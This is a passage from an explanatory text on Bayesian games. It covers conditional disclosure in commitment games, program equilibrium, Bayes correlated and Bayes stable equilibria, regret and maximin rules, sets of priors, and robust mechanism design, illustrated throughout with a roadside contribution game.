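| Disclosure on condition of a 0.7 share and no attack | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A strong country 2 won't disclose unconditionally, because it prefers war to doing so. If it can make disclosure depend on a binding commitment by country 1, both countries do better by avoiding war. A commitment without verification wouldn't be enough, since a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and take 0.7 instead of 0.3. If the inspectors could measure strength without seeing the weak point, unconditional disclosure would work again.

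### Commitment games

To model such agreements, DiGiovanni and Clifton add a stage to the Bayesian game. After learning their types, the players simultaneously submit one device each. Each player's device reads the other players' devices, then determines which players that player discloses their type to and what action they take. If everyone submits the agreed device, all players disclose their types to one another and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits something else, the others disclose their types only among themselves and punish the deviator.

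The solution is still a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but of the larger game. If players have these abilities, the modeller needs to add them to the list of actions but can keep the same equilibrium concept.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet two conditions. They must be feasible, meaning that some plan, possibly using a shared random signal, produces them. They must also be interim individually rational, meaning that for each player, the others have a punishment that leaves none of that player's types better off than under the plan. The deviator must not learn the others' types, so disclosure has to be selective. In the contribution game, the worst punishment is never to call. A low-cost driver can still get 0.7 against it, and a high-cost driver 0.2. The plan in which the cheaper driver calls gives them 0.775 and 0.8, so it is an equilibrium.

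Françoise Forges proved an earlier theorem for players who can commit but can't verify their types, and it also required incentive compatibility. Dropping that requirement matters when incentive compatibility rules out efficiency, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed it does in some bargaining problems with private information.

Conditional disclosure can matter even when players may disclose as much or as little as they like. In an all-pay auction between two firms with independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm discloses and a firm with value s bids s²/2. A firm with value 0.8 then has an expected payoff of 0.32. If the firms could disclose conditionally, they could agree that the one with the higher value makes a tiny bid and the other bids nothing, which would raise that firm's expected payoff to almost 0.64. The agreement depends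 on verification, because without it a firm with the lower value would exaggerate its value.

### Conditional disclosure by computer programs

The rule "I will disclose if you will" is circular when both sides adopt it. The devices in the theorem avoid this circularity by checking whether the others submitted the exact devices agreed on, so they don't cooperate with a device that behaves identically but differs in form. Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium solution to the prisoner's dilemma has the same limitation, because each player submits a program that cooperates only if the other's source code matches its own.

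Caspar Oesterheld's programs simulate each other instead. Each cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, so the process ends. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the method to private information with a program that simulates the others to find out whether they disclose their types and follow the plan. All copies use the same random draws to decide when to disclose and cooperate outright, which ensures that the simulations end even with more than two players.

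A deviator can exploit the rare cases of outright cooperation, so the result is an approximate equilibrium. No player can gain more than

ū · (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

where ū is the highest payoff in the game. For ε = 0.01 this is about 2 percent of ū.

Showing someone a program can also reveal the private information inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private data in separate modules, or letting copies of AI agents inspect each other in a sealed box that reports only their decisions. They present the framework as an ideal standard for AI agents that act on people's behalf, and wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough to meet it. Developers would also have to coordinate, both because independently trained agents may not be able to read each other's commitments and because the theorem allows many plans without selecting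 one.

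## What to use when no prior can be defended

Sometimes nobody can say how common each type is. In a one-off crisis between two governments, there are no records of similar governments to count, and there may be no record of who stops at accidents on a particular road. In the contribution game, the modeller then doesn't know p and can't tell which symmetric equilibrium applies. For example, high-cost drivers sometimes contribute if p = 0.1 but never do if p = 0.5.

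Some alternatives to Bayesian Nash equilibrium drop the prior but still assume that players can predict one another's strategies. Others keep a prior over payoffs but drop assumptions about information, and some require no prediction.

### Equilibria that hold for every type

A strategy is dominant if each type's action is best whatever the others do. If every player has a dominant strategy, no one needs a prior or has to assume the others are rational. The contribution game has no dominant strategies, because a driver of either type wants to call if the other doesn't and to drive on if the other does.

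An ex post equilibrium is a profile in which no player would want to change their action after learning everyone's type:

uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t) ≥ uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t) for every player i, type profile t and action a.

An ex post equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for every prior, because a strategy that is a best response at every type profile is also a best response on average under any beliefs. Players must still predict each other's strategies. Brown University's *Bayesian games* adds that they needn't maximise expected payoffs.

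Two profiles of the contribution game compare as follows:

| Costs | Player 1 always contributes, player 2 never does | Only low-cost types contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | Nobody wants to change | Each gets 0.7 and would have got 1 by staying out |
| One low, one high | Nobody wants to change | Nobody wants to change |
| Both high | Nobody wants to change | Each gets 0 and would have got 0.2 by contributing |

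The first profile is an ex post equilibrium, and the second isn't. The only other ex post equilibrium swaps the players' roles. If any type of player 1 contributes for certain, every type of player 2 must stay out, and then every type of player 1 must contribute. No ex post equilibrium involves randomising, because player 1 would have to contribute with probability 0.7 to make a low-cost player 2 indifferent and 0.2 to make a high-cost one indifferent.

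As before, something visible must settle which driver is player 1, and the driver with the higher cost may have to call.

Many games have no ex post equilibrium. Suppose the high cost is 1.2 instead of 0.8, so high-cost types never contribute. A low-cost player must then contribute when facing a high-cost one. Since players can't see each other's types, two low-cost players also both contribute, and each would rather have stayed out. So this game has no ex post equilibrium, although at p = 0.5 it has a Bayesian equilibrium, which is also its only rationalizable profile. The Brown notes give an example with the same problem, in which player 2 wants to copy player 1's action but can't see the type that determines it.

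### When the players may know more than the modeller

A modeller may have good data on costs but no idea what the drivers know about each other. For example, they might recognise each other's cars or see the same road sign. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, keep the prior over payoffs and allow any further information consistent with a common prior.

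They do this by imagining a mediator who knows everything that affects payoffs and privately recommends an action to each player. Let σ(a | t) be the probability that the mediator recommends the actions a when the types are t. The rule σ is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if every player always wants to follow the recommendation. For every player i, type tᵢ, recommended action aᵢ and alternative a′, this obedience condition is

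Σ P(t) · σ(a | t) · uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ; t) ≥ Σ P(t) · σ(a | t) · uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ; t)

where both sums run over the others' types t₋ᵢ and recommendations a₋ᵢ. As with self-confirming equilibrium, t₋ᵢ can include facts that no player observes.

No such mediator has to exist. In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) prove that these rules describe exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when players know their types and may also observe additional signals. Every Bayesian Nash equilibrium is therefore a Bayes correlated equilibrium, and every finite game has a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

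In the contribution game, suppose the mediator picks one driver at random and tells only that driver to contribute. Each driver can then infer what the other will do, and faces the same choice as in one of the one-sided equilibria. So both obey whether their cost is low or high, and whatever p is. The victim always gets help, as with the roadside number, compared with 75 percent of the time in the symmetric equilibrium at p = 0.5.

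Other rules do worse. The obedience condition is linear in σ, so a linear program can find the lowest possible probability of help. At p = 0.5 it is about 58 percent, and the mediator reaches it as follows:

- If both costs are high, the mediator tells both drivers to stay out.
- If both are low, the mediator tells one driver, picked at random, to contribute.
- If the costs differ, the mediator tells neither to contribute with probability 0.35, only the low-cost driver with probability 0.34 and only the high-cost driver with probability 0.31.

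A high-cost driver told to "stay out" then expects the other driver to contribute with probability 0.2, while a low-cost driver told the same expects 0.7. At these probabilities, both are only just willing to obey.

The modeller can therefore say only that help arrives between 58 and 100 percent of the time. Bergemann and Morris (2016) show that the set of possible outcomes shrinks if players are sure to have more information, because better-informed players are harder to induce to follow a recommendation. If both drivers always know both costs, the lowest possible probability of help rises to about 65 percent.

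In some games the prediction is more precise. Bergemann and Morris study a large population in which each person's best action is

a = r · E[A] + s · E[θ] + k

where A is the population's average action, θ is an uncertain state, and E is the person's own expectation. Averaging over people and states replaces the personal expectations with the true means. The mean action must then be (s · mean of θ + k)/(1 − r), whatever anyone knows. With r = 0.5, s = 1, k = 0 and a mean state of 10, it is 20 in every equilibrium. Information affects only how much actions vary, and how closely they follow the state and one another.

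The same approach limits what an analyst can learn from data. Bergemann and Morris find that, without restrictions on information, the analyst can't tell from observed actions and states whether r is positive (people want to do more when others do more) or negative (they want to do less).

### When players can see and revise

The drivers act once and leave. Two neighbours who share a private road also play a contribution game if either can pay for clearing snow, but each sees what the other does and can change their mind next week. The symmetric Bayesian equilibrium can lead to neither or both of them paying, and neither outcome will last. If neither pays, a high-cost neighbour will start paying, since a payoff of 0.2 is better than 0. If both pay, either can stop.

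*Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2022) proposes Bayes stable equilibrium for such cases. The mediator announces all the recommendations publicly, and each player must still want to follow their own after seeing everyone else's. The sums in the formula no longer run over a₋ᵢ, so the inequality must hold separately for each combination of the others' actions. This condition is stricter, so every Bayes stable equilibrium is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

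If values are private and players know their own payoffs, a player who sees the others' actions does not need to know their types. Koh shows that the Bayes stable outcomes are then the pure Nash equilibria of the game in which all types are known. In the neighbours' game, exactly one neighbour pays for every pair of costs and every p, but Bayes stability does not determine which one.

A stable outcome may depend on both players' types, for example if the neighbour with the lower cost always pays. This differs from ex post equilibrium, where each player's action can depend only on their own type. With a high cost of 1.2, the game has no ex post equilibrium but does have stable outcomes. In these, one neighbour pays if both costs are low, the low-cost neighbour pays if only one cost is low, and nobody pays if both are high.

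With interdependent values, the prior matters again. In Koh's example, a coffee chain's own research finds a neighbourhood unattractive. The chain may reconsider if it sees Starbucks open there, because Starbucks is known for good market research. How far the chain should revise its view depends on how often Starbucks enters good neighbourhoods and how often it enters bad ones.

Koh used Bayes correlated equilibrium and Bayes stable equilibrium to estimate which payoffs could explain the locations of McDonald's and Burger King restaurants in the United States. Common assumptions about what the chains know could rule out all payoffs, and making no assumptions left too many possibilities to be informative. Koh obtained informative estimates by assuming that McDonald's knows its own payoffs and that Burger King may know nothing. Under these assumptions, the set of possible payoffs had at most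 5 percent of the volume under Bayes stable equilibrium that it had under Bayes correlated equilibrium, with volume measured by multiplying the ranges of the parameters.

This precision depends on players being able to easily revise their choices while their circumstances stay the same. A restaurant that stays open only because closing is expensive doesn't show that its owner is content with the rivals' choices. There may also be no stable outcome, as with the thief and the policeman, where one of them will want to switch whichever places they choose.

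### Guarding against the worst case or against regret

A player who can't predict the other's strategy can still choose by a rule that needs no probabilities. The most cautious such rule, maximin, picks the action with the best worst-case payoff. Calling guarantees a driver 0.7 at the low cost and 0.2 at the high cost, while driving on can bring 0, so both types call. If both drivers follow maximin, each calls in case the other drives on, but neither ever does, so one of the two calls is always unnecessary.

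Another rule minimises the largest possible regret, which is the difference between the payoff a player gets and the best they could have got given what the other did:

| Type and action | Regret if the other contributes | Regret if the other stays out | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, contribute | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Low cost, stay out | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| High cost, contribute | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
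| High cost, stay out | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Low-cost types contribute and high-cost types stay out, as in the symmetric equilibrium at p = 0.5. This strategy depends only on the costs, so it is the same for every p. At p = 0.1, victims would get help only 19 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent in the symmetric Bayesian equilibrium.

The result also depends on whether players may randomise. A player who contributes with probability x has a regret of xc if the other contributes and (1 − x)(1 − c) if not. The maximum regret is smallest at x = 1 − c, so low-cost types contribute with probability 0.7 and high-cost types with probability 0.2. At p = 0.5, the chance of help falls from 75 to about 70 percent.

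Another disadvantage of regret is that adding an option nobody uses can change the choice. Suppose a high-cost driver gets a third option that pays 0.1 if the other driver contributes and 0.9 if not. The largest regret is now 0.8 from contributing and 0.9 from either of the other two actions, so the driver switches from staying out to contributing.

These rules are better suited to helping a player make a defensible choice than to forecasting what players will do. An analyst who uses them to forecast needs evidence that people decide this way.

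### Sets of priors

Players may be unable to settle on a single prior but still know that p lies in some range. Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, give each player a set of priors, which may differ between players. After learning their type, players update the priors by Bayes' rule, may discard some, and judge each action by its lowest expected payoff under the beliefs that remain. The model still assumes that players know one another's strategies.

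In the contribution game, suppose both players know only that p is between 0.1 and 0.9. The payoff from contributing is certain, while the payoff from staying out is lowest if low costs are rare. Players therefore act as if p were 0.1, and high-cost types contribute with probability 1/9. The symmetric equilibrium changes with the range as follows:

| Possible values of p | Low-cost type contributes | High-cost type contributes | Chance of help if p is really 0.5 |
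|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always | Never | 75% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Always | Never | 75% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | Always | With probability 1/9 | 80% |
| 0 to 1 | Always | With probability 1/5 | 84% |

Even when p can take any value, the players are less cautious than under maximin, because they guard only against a high-cost partner, not against every possible action. The equilibria in which one player always contributes exist in every row.

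Players who ignore probabilities and prepare for the worst type of partner also reach the result in the last row. Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas introduced this approach in 2006 as robust games. Players in a robust game know which payoffs are possible but not how likely they are, and maximise their worst-case payoff given the others' strategies. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) notes that equilibria exist under standard regularity conditions. The paper expands the set of possible payoffs from a single point to its full size and measures how the equilibrium responds. The table above does the same with p, and a modest range doesn't change the result.

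Caution about probabilities can make players strictly prefer to randomise. If someone must bet on one of two outcomes with no idea of the odds, either bet could be sure to lose, but tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees an even chance of winning. Kajii and Ui therefore define two kinds of equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, players may randomise in this way. In an equilibrium in beliefs, each player picks a definite action, and the probabilities describe only what the other players expect. The fixed-point argument used for ordinary Bayesian games shows that both kinds exist in every game with finitely many players, actions and states.

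Existence depends on the players being cautious. Azrieli and Teper (2009), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium existence in games with incomplete information*, allow almost any way of valuing a list f of payoffs, one for each state. They require only that the value J(f) changes continuously and never falls when every payoff rises. An equilibrium then exists in every finite game if and only if all players are uncertainty averse, meaning that

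J(αf + (1 − α)g) ≥ min{J(f), J(g)}

for all lists f and g and every α between 0 and 1. In words, a mixture is never worse than both of its parts.

Their counterexample has two optimists, who judge each strategy by its best-case payoff. Player 1 wants to match player 2, and player 2 wants to avoid a match. One state pays out only if player 2 chooses L, and the other only if player 2 chooses R. If player 2 tosses a coin, player 1's best-case payoff is 1/2 from either action but only 1/4 from also tossing a coin. Neither player will ever randomise, and the game has no equilibrium without randomisation.

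Optimism doesn't always prevent equilibrium. If optimistic drivers think p is between 0.1 and 0.9, low-cost types contribute with probability 7/9 in the symmetric equilibrium, and high-cost types never do. If the true p is 0.5, help arrives about 63 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when drivers are cautious.

In that comparison, caution is useful because each driver's extra calls benefit the other. Caution can also be excessive, as in an example from Kajii and Ui. Player 2 chooses between a safe action with a payoff of 0 and a risky one with a payoff of 1, or −2 if an event E occurs. Player 1 wants to match player 2's action. Everyone agrees that E has a small probability, such as 0.01, and without further information both choose the risky action.

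Now player 2 receives one of two signals. The two are equally likely when E occurs, but nobody knows how the other 99 percent of cases are divided between them. If all of those cases come with the other signal, the one player 2 received proves that E has occurred. Player 2 can't rule this out after either signal, so player 2 always plays safe. Player 1 is certain of the probability of E but follows player 2, and their average payoffs are 1 and 0.

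Before the signal arrives, player 2 would value a commitment to the risky action at 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97. The ex ante and interim conditions therefore lead to different actions here, although they agree when there is a single prior. The result also depends on the updating rule. If player 2 kept only the priors under which the observed signal was most likely, the probability of E would be about 0.005, and player 2 would take the risky action. A modeller who uses sets of priors must justify the set and the way players update it.

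### Designing a game that needs no prior

Someone who can set the rules may be able to choose ones that make a prior unnecessary for bidders. In a first-price auction between two bidders, a bidder with a value of 0.6 bids 0.3 if values are uniform between 0 and 1, but 0.4 if the probability of a value below v is v². In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid, bidding 0.6 is dominant whatever the distribution. Bidding more could only add wins at prices above 0.6, and bidding less could only lose wins at prices below 0.6.

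Bergemann and Morris developed this idea into robust mechanism design, in which the designer chooses rules whose outcome does not depend on what players believe about each other. They showed in 2005 that, for a large class of problems, a designer can achieve a given outcome under all possible beliefs if and only if the designer can make honest reporting an ex post equilibrium. With private values, honest reporting is then a dominant strategy, because it must be a player's best choice whatever the others report.

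In the contribution game, a payment can make drivers state their costs honestly. If the two statements differ, the driver who states the low cost calls, and the other pays that driver 0.25. If the statements match, a coin toss decides who calls, and nobody pays. Each driver's expected payoff is then:

| Own cost | Other driver states | Payoff from honesty | Payoff from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.85 | 0.75 |
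| Low | High | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| High | Low | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| High | High | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Honesty is better in every row, so neither driver needs to know p. Any payment strictly between 0.15 and 0.4 would have the same effect. Help always arrives, and the driver with the lower cost provides it. At p = 0.5, each driver gets 0.7875 on average, the same as if they could prove their costs.

The designer must be able to enforce all of this. A driver who could opt out and leave the other to call would get 1, more than any payoff in the table. The payments also balance only because there are two possible costs. If costs can take any value in a range, no payments between the drivers can both balance and make honesty a dominant strategy while the driver with the lower cost always calls. The designer must then add or remove money, or accept that the driver with the higher cost sometimes calls.

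### Matching the substitute to the failure

| What fails | What to use | What it still requires | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior is credible, but players can predict one another's strategies | Ex post equilibrium | Correct predictions of strategies | Often doesn't exist; may ignore costs |
| Players can't predict strategies either | Dominant strategies if they exist, otherwise maximin or minimax regret | Known own payoffs | Maximin can be too cautious; regret can depend on unused options |
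| Only a range of priors is credible | Equilibrium with sets of priors, or a robust game | Cautious players and, with sets of priors, an updating rule | Possible excess caution; plans may change after players learn their types |
| The modeller knows the prior over payoffs but not the players' information | Bayes correlated equilibrium | A common prior | A range of outcomes, often wide |
| Players see one another's actions and revise their own | Bayes stable equilibrium | Cheap revision and lasting circumstances | May not exist |
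| Players hold different priors | Interim equilibrium with each type's own beliefs, or interim correlated rationalizability | Known beliefs; for equilibrium, correct predictions of strategies too | Equilibrium may be hard to justify; rationalizability may exclude nothing |
| Players get too little feedback | Self-confirming equilibrium | Settled play and known feedback | More possible outcomes |
| Players treat their own choices as evidence | Dependency equilibrium | Beliefs about how the choices are related | Many equilibria |
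| No exact equilibrium exists | Epsilon-equilibrium, or a game with finitely many types and actions | A stated epsilon or grid | Some types may still gain a lot; results may depend on the grid |
| No prior is credible, but someone can set the rules | A mechanism in which honesty is dominant or ex post optimal | Power to enforce the rules | May need outside money or give up efficiency |
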